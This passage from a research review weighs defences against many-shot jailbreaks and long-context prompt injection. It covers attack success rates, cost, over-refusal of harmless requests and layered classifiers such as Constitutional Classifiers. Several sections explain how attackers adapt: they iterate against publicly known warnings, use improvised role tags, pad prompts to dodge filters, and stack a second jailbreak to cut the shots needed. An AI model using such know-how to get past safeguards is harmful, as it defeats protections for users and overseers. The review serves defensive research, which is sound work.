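Doubling the number of shots did not make the test harder for the defences. The researchers suggest this may be because a model with 8 billion parameters makes poor use of very long inputs, or because Llama 3.1's safety training, which covered long-context attacks, worked best at certain lengths. On Claude 2.0, the attack kept getting stronger up to 205 shots, so a defence that only held steady on Llama might become less effective on a model like Claude 2.0.

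Results from different teams are also hard to combine. Chen and colleagues used the same model, the same set of requests (AdvBench) and the same kind of judge as *PANDAS*, yet they report that an undefended 32-shot attack succeeded 74.8% of the time. *PANDAS* reports 31.9%, even with three attempts per request, and at most 45.0% for the ordinary attack at any length. The teams may have used different harmful examples.

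Results also differ for perplexity filters. Chen and colleagues found that a filter lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests from 63.5% to 56.5% on Llama and from 39.5% to 35.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. In *PANDAS*, filtering made no difference. Attack success rates with SafeEnd from 32 to 256 shots are much lower than any in the *PANDAS* table, but they come from a different attack, and another team would need to test SafeEnd alongside the other defences to confirm the advantage.

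### What prompt injection adds

Other evidence on length comes from 2026 research on prompt injection, where an attacker hides hostile instructions in a document that a model will read. For example, a job applicant might add a line to their CV telling the model to recommend them.

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the document. The injected instruction may also ask for something that safety training never covered, such as giving a weak paper a high score. Mia and colleagues count prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety rule. An injected instruction is typically a few lines in a long, harmless document, whereas in a many-shot attack the long text itself is the attack.

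In both problems, though, a defender who adds a short text to the prompt needs it to keep working as the rest of the input grows.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested prompt injection in paper reviews, job applications, code reviews and email summaries, with inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They concluded that earlier tests, which mostly used tens or hundreds of tokens, had made defences look much better than they are. At most 1% of attacks succeeded on three older benchmarks against MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, but 78% succeeded in the new paper-review test.

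That comparison changes the task as well as the length. A more careful experiment kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and varied only how much of the paper the model received. MetaSecAlign stopped every attack when the model saw only the abstract. The success rate was 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. PromptLocate, which tries to find the injected text and remove it, went from 13% to 19% and then 45%. (In their discussion, Liu and colleagues give PromptLocate's failure rate as 74%, but their tables have 45%.)

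Three simple changes to the prompt left the attack's success rate at 90% or higher, even with the abstract alone. These were adding an instruction to the model, marking off the document with delimiters, and repeating the user's task after the document. They had also done little on the older benchmarks, where the best of them lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 59%. Because these methods were already weak there, the finding that short tests overstate a defence applies only to the fine-tuned model and the removal method.

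Length also can't fully explain the difference from older benchmarks. SecInfer, a method that uses extra computation when the model answers, let through at most 1% of attacks on those benchmarks but 92% on an abstract alone. The new task or the new attack must have been harder for it.

### A reminder that failed on longer documents

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, separated length from subject matter in another way. They took 694 questions with short source texts and had a language model expand each text to about 4,000 words (4,900 tokens) while keeping the sentence with the answer. They then inserted hostile instructions and tested several defences, including a reminder to the model at the start not to follow instructions in the data.

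In one set of attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, the reminder cut the success rate from 90% to 61% on the short texts, but only from 99% to 98% on the long ones.

Phan and colleagues call these attacks adaptive, but they adapted them to their own defence, MINE, not to the reminder. Against five standard attacks on the same model, the reminder's average failure rate rose from 43% on the shorter texts to 81% on the long ones, which was worse than the 76% with no defence. On the other two models, the reminder did no worse on long texts than on shorter ones. It was useless on Llama 3.2 3B at both lengths, and its failure rate on Qwen3 30B was about 71% at both.

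Repeating the user's question after the document held up better. Against the standard attacks, its failure rate fell on all three models as the texts grew, for example from 29% to 25% on Llama 3.1 70B. Against the attacks written for MINE, it rose from 16% to 40%. These experiments did not test many-shot jailbreaking, but the results fit the evidence from refusals that text at the end of a prompt has more influence than text at the start.

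A developer could not use MINE's method unchanged against many-shot attacks. It keeps the parts of a document most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest. This requires a question from someone the system can trust, but in a jailbreak the question comes from the attacker.

### Extending the 2024 result to a million tokens

The longest attacks in the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest texts in *MINE*. A million-token context window is about 14 times the length of those attacks. It would hold nearly 3,000 shots of the same average length, compared with the 205 that Anil and colleagues used to test the Cautionary Warning Defence.

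The power law gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. Suppose, as before, that a 2% success rate under the warnings corresponds to a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 3.9 at 205 shots, and that the curve has no floor. Multiplying the number of shots by 14 divides the NLL by 14^a, where a is the slope. If the slope is 0.5, the NLL falls to about 1.0 and the success rate rises to about 35%. If the slope is 0.1, the NLL falls only to 3.0 and the success rate rises to about 5%.

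Nobody has published the slope with the warnings in place, so either forecast could be right. The curve might also bend long before a million tokens, as it seems to have done for Llama 3.1 8B.

Longer prompts could also weaken input sanitisation. Anil and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of improvised role tags became more like its representations of genuine tags as the prompt included more examples. The 48-shot tests of sanitisation may have been too short to show the full effect.

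### Why a fixed warning is an easy target

An attacker can practise against a fixed warning. The wording of both the Cautionary Warning Defence and SafeEnd's refusal is public, so the attacker can add the same text to a private copy of an open model, or to requests sent through an API, and try many versions of an attack. The attacker can then keep the versions that came closest to working, vary them and try again. A version that works may also work on every other system that uses the same model and the same text.

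Keeping the warning's wording secret would slow this process, but the attacker could still learn from the system's answers. Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows the design of a defence, because such secrets tend to leak. Choosing at random from several warnings would also make the search harder, though an attacker could look for a prompt that works against most of them.

A low success rate offers less protection than it seems when the attacker can keep trying. If each new version of an attack had an independent 2% chance of working, the attacker would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 versions and 87% in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never succeed, but attackers also choose versions deliberately and learn something from each failure.

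In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues did not test the Cautionary Warning Defence, the In-Context Defence or SafeEnd, so their study provides no success rate for them. It is mainly a reason to distrust any low rate measured with a fixed set of attacks. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it would be to defeat. A defence that fails such a test may still stop people who only copy known attacks.

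Evidence on the defences in earlier sections is thin and mixed. The In-Context Defence did badly against character strings optimised while it was in place, but an attack adapted to goal prioritisation gained only about four points on ChatGPT. The second result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack by the defence's inventors. *MINE*, like the In-Context Defence, was weaker against adapted attacks. On long texts with Llama 3.1 70B, it let through 0.4% of standard attacks but 23% of those its inventors designed to get past it.

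Attackers don't always need a search to adapt. An attacker who knows a system strips role tags can use improvised ones, and one who expects a filter for harmful examples can fill the prompt with harmless text.

### Combining attacks

Attackers can also adapt by adding a second jailbreak to the many-shot prompt. Anil and colleagues tried this on requests about regulated goods, using a known technique that puts the model's tendency to follow instructions in conflict with its safety training. The combination made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tested. In separate experiments on HarmBench, combining attacks also helped the attacker.

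Combining longer prompts with an optimised string of characters worked less well. The string made a harmful answer far more likely when the prompt contained no examples, but had much less effect in longer prompts. Anil and colleagues suspected that the string's effect depended on its position in the text.

The power law shows why a successful combination shortens the attack. If the floor is zero, the number of shots an attacker needs is:

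n = (C / T)^(1/a)

C is the curve's starting height (its intercept), a is its slope, and T is the NLL the attacker needs to reach. With the earlier invented values of C = 8, a = 0.5 and T = 1, a second technique that halves C would cut the number of shots needed from 64 to 16.

Halving C reduces the number of shots needed by much more when the slope is flatter. With a = 0.25, it cuts the number from 4,096, which is too many for a million-token window, to 256, which fit easily. A defence that flattens the slope therefore makes extra shots less effective, but it also makes a second jailbreak more useful to the attacker. Even with a slope of zero, the attacker could succeed if the second technique lowered C far enough by itself.

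This calculation assumes that the second technique lowers C by the same factor whatever defence is in place. A warning might weaken both techniques, or the second technique might cause the model to ignore the warning. Anil and colleagues did not measure either effect.

### The conditions of each test

The table lists the longest test of each main defence against many-shot attacks. "No" in the fourth column means the researchers did not change the attack to get around the defence. The adaptive tests of the In-Context Defence and goal prioritisation used much shorter prompts, so the table omits them. The entry for a length cap is an estimate from attacks on undefended models, because the researchers did not test a cap.

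| Defence | Model | Longest attack | Did the attacker adapt? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary Warning Defence | Claude 2.0 | 205 shots, nearly 70,000 tokens | No | Anil and colleagues |
| In-Context Defence | Claude 2.0 | 205 shots, nearly 70,000 tokens | No | Anil and colleagues |
| SafeEnd | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 256 shots | No | Chen and colleagues |
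| Goal prioritisation | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 shots, as reported | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Self-reminder | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 shots | No | *PANDAS* |
| Retokenisation | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 shots | No | *PANDAS* |
| SmoothLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 shots | No | *PANDAS* |
| Perplexity filter | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 shots | No | *PANDAS* |
| Stripping role tags | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 shots | Partly, with improvised tags | Ackerman and Panickssery |
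| Paraphrasing | Vicuna 7B, Guanaco 7B, Alpaca 7B | No many-shot test | Not applicable | Jain and colleagues |
| Summarising the prompt | GPT-4 and other models | No many-shot test | Not applicable | *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* |
| Guard models | Six guards, tested on their own | About 26,000 words on average | No | Chen, Wu and Hu |
| Length cap | Six Llama and Qwen models | About 128,000 tokens | Not applicable | Kim and colleagues |

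## What do these defences cost ordinary users?

A system that modifies or screens prompts usually does this to everyone's prompts, nearly all of which are harmless. The model may then refuse harmless requests (over-refusal), give worse answers, or take longer and use more computing power. It may also become worse at learning from examples. This is a particular concern with long-context attacks, because a many-shot attack exploits the same ability that people rely on when they give a model 200 customer emails sorted by topic and ask it to sort the next one.

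Anil and colleagues left the Cautionary Warning Defence's effect on ordinary use to future work. The nearest later evidence comes from tests of self-reminders.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers often measure over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Chen and colleagues tested SafeEnd on XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. On Llama 3.1 8B, over-refusal rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. The XSTest increase is equivalent to half a prompt, so SafeEnd had practically no effect on that test. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and doubled on OKTest, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

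Chen and colleagues compared these rates with those of one fine-tuning method, which raised over-refusal on Llama to 28.0% and 17.0%. They did not report over-refusal for the In-Context Defence, the perplexity filter or goal prioritisation, so their tests don't show whether SafeEnd causes less over-refusal than other prompt changes.

Self-reminders did worse in a September 2026 comparison by Mia and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, a self-reminder raised the refusal rate on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts from 8.0% to 22.0%. On a newer model, Qwen3.5 4B, it raised the rate from 2.4% to 4.8%. The In-Context Defence made little difference on Llama (7.2%) but raised the rate on Qwen to 7.6%. Paraphrasing raised the rate much more, to 33.2% on Llama and 18.8% on Qwen. A defence called Prompt Guard stopped every attack in the study, but it also refused every harmless prompt on both models.

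The Cautionary Warning Defence might cause fewer refusals than a self-reminder, because it tells the model that the question may be harmless. Or it might cause more, because it raises the possibility of a trick. A developer would have to test it on the specific model.

Some evaluations test too few harmless prompts to show how much a defence affects ordinary users. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) did not measure refusals of harmless prompts under a self-reminder, and tested three other defences on only 10 harmless prompts. Even if a filter blocked none of those 10, it could still block up to 26% of harmless prompts in general (95% confidence limit).

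### A comparison of eleven defences

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured refusals, accuracy and running costs for 11 defences on six small open models. The harmless prompts came from XSTest and from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The researchers also tested the models on school mathematics, instruction-following, and exam questions on health, law and mathematics.

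The table gives the study's results on Qwen2 7B for defences that act on the input. The refusal columns count only full refusals because the partial ones are hard to interpret. For example, the study lists 40.2% full and 70.9% partial refusals for Phi-3.5 with retokenisation, which add up to more than 100%.

| Defence | Ordinary queries refused | XSTest prompts refused | School mathematics correct | Seconds per query |
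|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 8.0% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Self-reminder | 1.6% | 2.4% | 75% | 8.6 |
| In-Context Defence | 2.4% | 6.4% | 78% | 7.5 |
| Goal prioritisation | 1.2% | 5.6% | 2% | 7.9 |
| Perplexity filter | 43.3% | 18.4% | 80% | 8.9 |
| Retokenisation | 13.0% | 16.1% | 68% | 7.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 3.2% | 7.2% | 65% | 9.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 3.5% | 14.9% | 72% | 46.7 |

The perplexity filter refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary queries on all six models, and it hardly improved safety. On Qwen2, the share of XSTest's harmful prompts that the model answered fell only from 15% to 14%. The study calls such filters "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants because the filter preserved accuracy, but that advice is hard to accept given these results.

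A perplexity filter doesn't have to be this strict. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which compared its own defence with several others, reports that a perplexity filter wrongly rejected about 8% of queries and SmoothLLM about 4%. The choice of threshold could explain much of the difference between 8% and 43%. Short, casual queries also give a model little context for predicting the next word, so they may have higher perplexity than long documents. The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to false alarms on long prompts.

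Self-reminders affected models very differently. In the table, the reminder reduced refusals on XSTest, but on Llama 3.1 8B it raised full refusals from 4.8% to 11.7%. Mia and colleagues also found that a reminder more than doubled over-refusal on that model. The reminder lowered that model's score on school mathematics from 81% to 48%, but lowered Mistral 7B's by only one point.

### Worse answers, or answers in the wrong format?

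Goal prioritisation appears to have left Qwen2 almost unable to do school mathematics, as its score fell from 80% to 2%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 81% to 8%, but Chen and colleagues report a much smaller drop for that model on the same test, from 78.1% to 76.5%.

They may have used a different version of the method, but the scoring could also be responsible. The model writes out its reasoning first, so software that looks for a number in a particular place might miss a correct answer. A developer can't tell from the published scores whether the model lost the ability to do arithmetic or just changed how it presented the result.

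It is easier to see how paraphrasing could make answers worse, since the model never sees the user's exact words. Mia and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate answers to XSTest's harmless prompts for relevance, quality and helpfulness. Paraphrasing cut the combined score from about 76% to 47% on Llama and 48% on Qwen. A self-reminder left the score almost unchanged on Llama and raised it to 82% on Qwen.

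SafeEnd lowered scores slightly in tests by Chen and colleagues. They ran five general tests, including mathematics, science and conversation, and two tests of long documents. On Llama, the average score fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Across all four models, no individual score fell by more than 0.7 points. The In-Context Defence lowered scores by up to 1.5 points, and goal prioritisation by up to 2.8.

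### Delay

Chen and colleagues also measured the delay each defence added to a 64-shot prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds, the In-Context Defence 0.3, a perplexity filter 0.9 and goal prioritisation 7.5. SafeEnd and the In-Context Defence only lengthen the prompt, while the filter has to process the whole prompt separately.

The 7.5 seconds came from their five-response version of goal prioritisation. In Mia and colleagues' tests on Llama, goal prioritisation added only about 0.7 seconds to a total response time of 13.6 seconds.

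SmoothLLM is slow because the model has to answer every altered copy of the prompt. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Qwen2 took nearly six times as long with SmoothLLM as without it and used about six times the energy. Mia and colleagues found that SmoothLLM raised the response time from 14 to 59 seconds on Llama and from 72 to 825 seconds on Qwen3.5, which writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers. Running the copies at the same time would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

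### What a 70,000-token prompt would cost

The prompts in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* averaged about 40 to 70 tokens before any defence. Adding 50 tokens can double the length of such a prompt but would add little to a long document. A prompt of 70,000 tokens, about the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0, is a better basis for estimating costs in long-context use. If a provider charges $3 per million input tokens, reading that prompt once costs $0.21.

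| Defence | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | $0.21 |
| A 100-token text at the end | 70,100 | $0.2103 |
| One extra pass by a guard model | 140,000 | Up to $0.42 |
| Ten altered copies | 700,000 | $2.10 |

The appended text adds about 0.14% to the input. A guard model doubles the text that the system reads, but the guard is often much smaller than the main model. If it costs a tenth as much per token, the total is about $0.23. Ten altered copies multiply the input cost by ten and require ten answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model writes 5,000 tokens instead of 500. When a model works as an agent, these costs can recur at each of the many calls it makes during a task.

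### Why the position of added text affects the cost

As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Later tokens don't change those results, so if two requests begin with the same 70,000 tokens, a provider that has kept the results from the first request can reuse them for the second. This saves a lot of computation when someone asks several questions about one long document.

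When a defence adds text at the end of the prompt, the provider can reuse the stored results for the document, and the model only has to process the new question and the added text. Inserting a sentence at the start changes the context of every later token, so the model has to process the whole document again. SmoothLLM makes random changes throughout each copy of the prompt, so the provider can reuse results only up to the first change.

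A fixed warning at the start adds little expense if every request includes it, because the provider can store and reuse the results of processing it. It costs more if the system adds the warning partway through a conversation, for example after a classifier flags something, or chooses a different warning each time. The Cautionary Warning Defence puts text at both ends of the prompt, so keeping the opening paragraph the same from the first message lets a developer reuse stored results.

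### Learning from long lists of examples

If many-shot attacks work through ordinary in-context learning, a defence that made the model ignore patterns in its input would weaken harmless learning as well as the attack. A defence that only made the model more sensitive to harmful requests could stop the attack without affecting harmless tasks, such as sorting emails based on examples in the prompt.

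Defences could interfere with a harmless list of examples in different ways. SafeEnd puts a refusal after the user's request, so the last example in the prompt has nothing to do with the task. Summarising could remove the examples, and a strict length cap would keep most of them out. SmoothLLM's random changes could damage exact details such as product codes. Stripping role tags should do less harm to a list of labelled emails, but could spoil a request for help with chat software that uses those tags.

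Most of the tests in this area would not reveal damage to a model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt. XSTest and OKTest use short, single requests, and GPQA, the science test that Chen and colleagues used, gives no examples. Their Loong test requires finding and combining information from several documents, which is a different skill.

Of the seven ability tests Chen and colleagues ran, LongBench v2 is the most likely to include some questions with many examples, but they report only an overall score. With SafeEnd, Llama's score fell from 27.0% to 26.8%. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25% and Llama's score had little room to fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 63.3% to 62.6%. That result is more reassuring about long prompts in general, but it doesn't isolate learning from examples.

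Ackerman and Panickssery used a more suitable test, on which their fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. Each example paired a sequence of 16 ones and zeros with a sequence of 16 words for "even" or "odd". The prompt contained 1 to 64 examples and no explanation, so the model had to work out the rule from them. But the researchers did not report results on this test for input sanitisation alone, and they did not test warnings or added refusals.

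The same test would work for any defence in this report. Researchers would give the model harmless lists of increasing length, with and without the defence, and compare how quickly its answers improve. Some lists should contain unpleasant content. For example, a moderator might supply 200 abusive messages, each labelled with the rule it breaks, and ask the model to label one more. This legitimate prompt closely resembles a many-shot attack, so a defence that handles sorted emails perfectly could still fail on it.

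## What do these defences add to a deployed system's other safeguards?

A provider that modifies prompts usually has other safeguards, such as safety training, input classifiers and limits on who may write assistant turns. An output classifier can stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Account monitoring covers multiple requests, so it can catch someone who fails 40 times before succeeding.

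A prompt change that stops only some attacks can still be worth having if the other safeguards miss those attacks. Its value depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as they do.

### How much a second layer helps

Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of attacks, and a warning fails to stop 10%. If the failures are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both, the figure is still 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the failures:

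P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates. If both are 10% and the correlation between misses is 0.5, the layers together miss 5.5% of attacks, so the second layer provides half the benefit it would if the misses were independent.

Warnings and safety training probably fail on many of the same attacks, because a warning relies on values the model learned in training. The self-reminder's weak results on Vicuna suggested this dependence. A separate classifier doesn't depend on the protected model's willingness to refuse, so it has a better chance of catching attacks that get past the model. But an attacker who knows about both layers will look for attacks that defeat both, so their failures may overlap more in practice than in tests.

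Account monitoring helps by limiting the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working and the provider suspends the account after five attempts, the attacker's chance of success is about 10%, compared with about 64% for 50 attempts. The attacker may be able to open another account, though.

False alarms add up across filters, as they do across the pieces of a long prompt. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they will block almost 2%.

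### CASCADE: combinations of guards and prompt changes

Luo and Han tested such combinations in their September 2026 study, using a selection method they call CASCADE. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences (input guards, input modifications and output guards).

The researchers first ran the attacks on six models and kept five effective attacks to represent the different types. They then dropped the defences that harmed ordinary answers most and tested the rest on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5. They chose these older models partly because attacks on them often succeed, which leaves more room to see a defence's effect. Each attack got 5 to 80 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and it succeeded on a request if any attempt worked.

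The table gives average changes relative to the undefended models, so a 30.5% reduction would lower a success rate of 80% to about 56%. The researchers measured answer quality separately, on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| In-Context Defence, ten refusals | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
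| In-Context Defence, then self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Best single input guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Four input guards | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Best single output guard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Four output guards | 87.6% | −9.1% |

Changing the prompt was by far the weakest of the three approaches. Two other modifications, which add optimised text to the prompt, reduced attack success by only about 2%. SmoothLLM didn't reach this stage because it ranked too low on answer quality.

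Luo and Han don't report how far the defences' failures overlapped, but their averages allow a rough check. Three of the output guards, used separately, left 33.0%, 29.2% and 32.8% of the original attack success. Together they left 13.3%, compared with about 3% if their failures had been independent. Guards at different stages overlapped less. A pair of input guards left 17.7% and a pair of output guards left 16.3%. All four together left 5.4%, compared with 2.9% if the two pairs had failed independently. The averages mix five attacks and two models, which limits the comparison, but it favours spreading defences across stages over stacking similar ones.

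The strongest pipeline the researchers recommend, with two input guards, a self-reminder and three output guards, reduced attack success by 97.4%. A simpler one, with no reminder and only two output guards, reduced it by 94.6%. Because the pipelines differ in two ways, the extra 2.8 points can't be attributed to the reminder. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the stronger pipeline led by 7.7 and 0.2 points respectively. With either pipeline, these models refused 7% to 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with none without a defence.

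None of the 19 attacks was many-shot jailbreaking, so CASCADE is poor evidence about long prompts, where the defences could rank quite differently. Adding two warnings to the prompt cut many-shot success on Claude 2.0 by 97% in relative terms, compared with 18% for the self-reminder in CASCADE, while many guard models get worse at detecting attacks as prompts get longer. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks hardly ever succeeded against them in pilot runs.

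### A classifier that reads only the answer

In April 2024, Anil and colleagues said little about Anthropic's existing mitigations, but wrote that the company was watching for variations of the attack that might evade detection. Anthropic has since published much more about another safeguard, which checks both the model's inputs and its answers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They used a language model to write training examples from the list and an automated process to add jailbreak attempts, some of them long. They then trained one classifier to screen the prompt and another to check the answer as it is generated. The second classifier can stop an answer partway through.

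The output classifier has an advantage against many-shot attacks because its input doesn't include the prompt. Hundreds of examples may lead the model to answer, but they can't dilute the text being classified or lead the classifier to follow their pattern. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier mitigates.

"Constitutional Classifiers" reports a test of a prototype safeguard that offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. Nobody found a single method that answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. However, the prototype was too strict for real use because it would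 have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

On a sample of the participants' prompts, the attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. This comparison may understate the effect of safety training, because the prompts came from people trying to get past safeguards, and many had changed their questions so much that even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers.

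A later version, focused on chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The researchers drew on many-shot jailbreaking and other published techniques to build their collection of attacks, but the success rates combine all the techniques tested, so they don't show how well the system handled long prompts.

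### The 2026 version reads the conversation too

Further testing found that attackers could disguise a request or an answer so that a classifier given only one of them would miss the harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a system that evaluates the answer together with the conversation before it.

Checking everything this way takes a lot of compute, so the system has two stages. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the protected model's internal states and needs almost no extra compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the system combined the two scores. The probe and the separate model had fewer errors in common than two separate models did. Combining the probe with a separate model also stopped more attacks than combining two separate models, as the calculation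 for two layers would suggest.

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It needed 3.5% as much extra computation as the previous generation. If that generation added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, as in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. In their own comparison, Cunningham and colleagues give the previous generation's refusal rate as 0.073%, so refusals fell by less than the 0.38% figure from 2025 suggests.

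Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in substantial detail. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't firmly establish that the new system is harder to break.

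The new design may have a disadvantage against long attacks. The 2025 output classifier didn't read the prompt, so the prompt's length didn't affect it. The new classifier does read the prompt, and the probe relies on internal states that a long prompt can shift. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they cut conversations to at most 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. The people who tested the full system may have tried longer prompts, but the main results aren't broken down by length.

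These classifiers also cover a narrow range of subjects. Both studies focused on weapons that could cause mass casualties, whereas the 2024 many-shot experiments included deception, discrimination and hateful content. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar focus at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does.

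### What Anthropic has reported about its 2026 models

Anthropic's recent models don't always refuse when a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5 launched in June with safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a less capable model. These safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are equally robust.

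Developers can also change classifiers quickly after a failure. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies only to this technique and doesn't predict how well the classifier would block a new one.

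Anthropic also still uses added text. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, describes weaknesses that the company largely dealt with by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that safety instructions in that prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API alone. This is evidence that a recent model still benefits from written instructions, but it concerns harmful requests in general, not long-context jailbreaks specifically. The claude.ai prompt doesn't apply to the API, so developers who use the API would have to write similar instructions themselves.

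Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes "preserved thinking", which is meant to stop API users from editing Claude's earlier context. It applies to Opus 5.5 for API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic says it is intended to make it harder to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If the measure also rejects assistant turns that Claude never wrote, it would block the simplest form of many-shot jailbreaking for those accounts, but not fake dialogues inside a user message.

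Luo and Han cite Anthropic's policy of applying stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. The policy made it harder for them to get consistent test results, but it should also hinder an attacker who needs many attempts.

Public results on long attacks are much harder to find. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of its cybersecurity safeguards. It also reports that, in agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. The summary's results on jailbreaks and harmful requests include no separate figure for many-shot attacks. A brief search found no many-shot success rate for a current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, although a full system card may contain one.

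### Where a prompt change could still earn its place

A warning is most useful where the classifiers are weak, for example on subjects they don't cover or in prompts too long for them to judge reliably. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of many-shot attacks, and the model behind it is as vulnerable as Claude 2.0 was. Without a warning, 61% of the missed attacks would succeed, or 6.1% of all attacks. With the two warnings, 0.2% of all attacks would succeed, if the attacks the classifier misses are no better than the others at overcoming a warning. A current model might be much less vulnerable, and the warnings would then add less.

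When a classifier is unsure, adding a warning is a milder response than blocking. A provider could add a warning to the most suspicious 5% of prompts and block only a small fraction of them. The provider should still record every flag. Without that record, a conversation in which the model refused after a warning may look harmless, and account monitoring could miss an attacker who is still practising.

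Acting before the model answers matters more when the model is an agent that can run code or send messages. Mia and colleagues found that an agent can give a safe final answer after unsafe planning, memory or tool use, so a filter on that answer may act too late. An input defence can act earlier, but checking only the user's first message isn't enough, because an agent keeps taking in new text from files, websites and other tools. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has added a separate classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.
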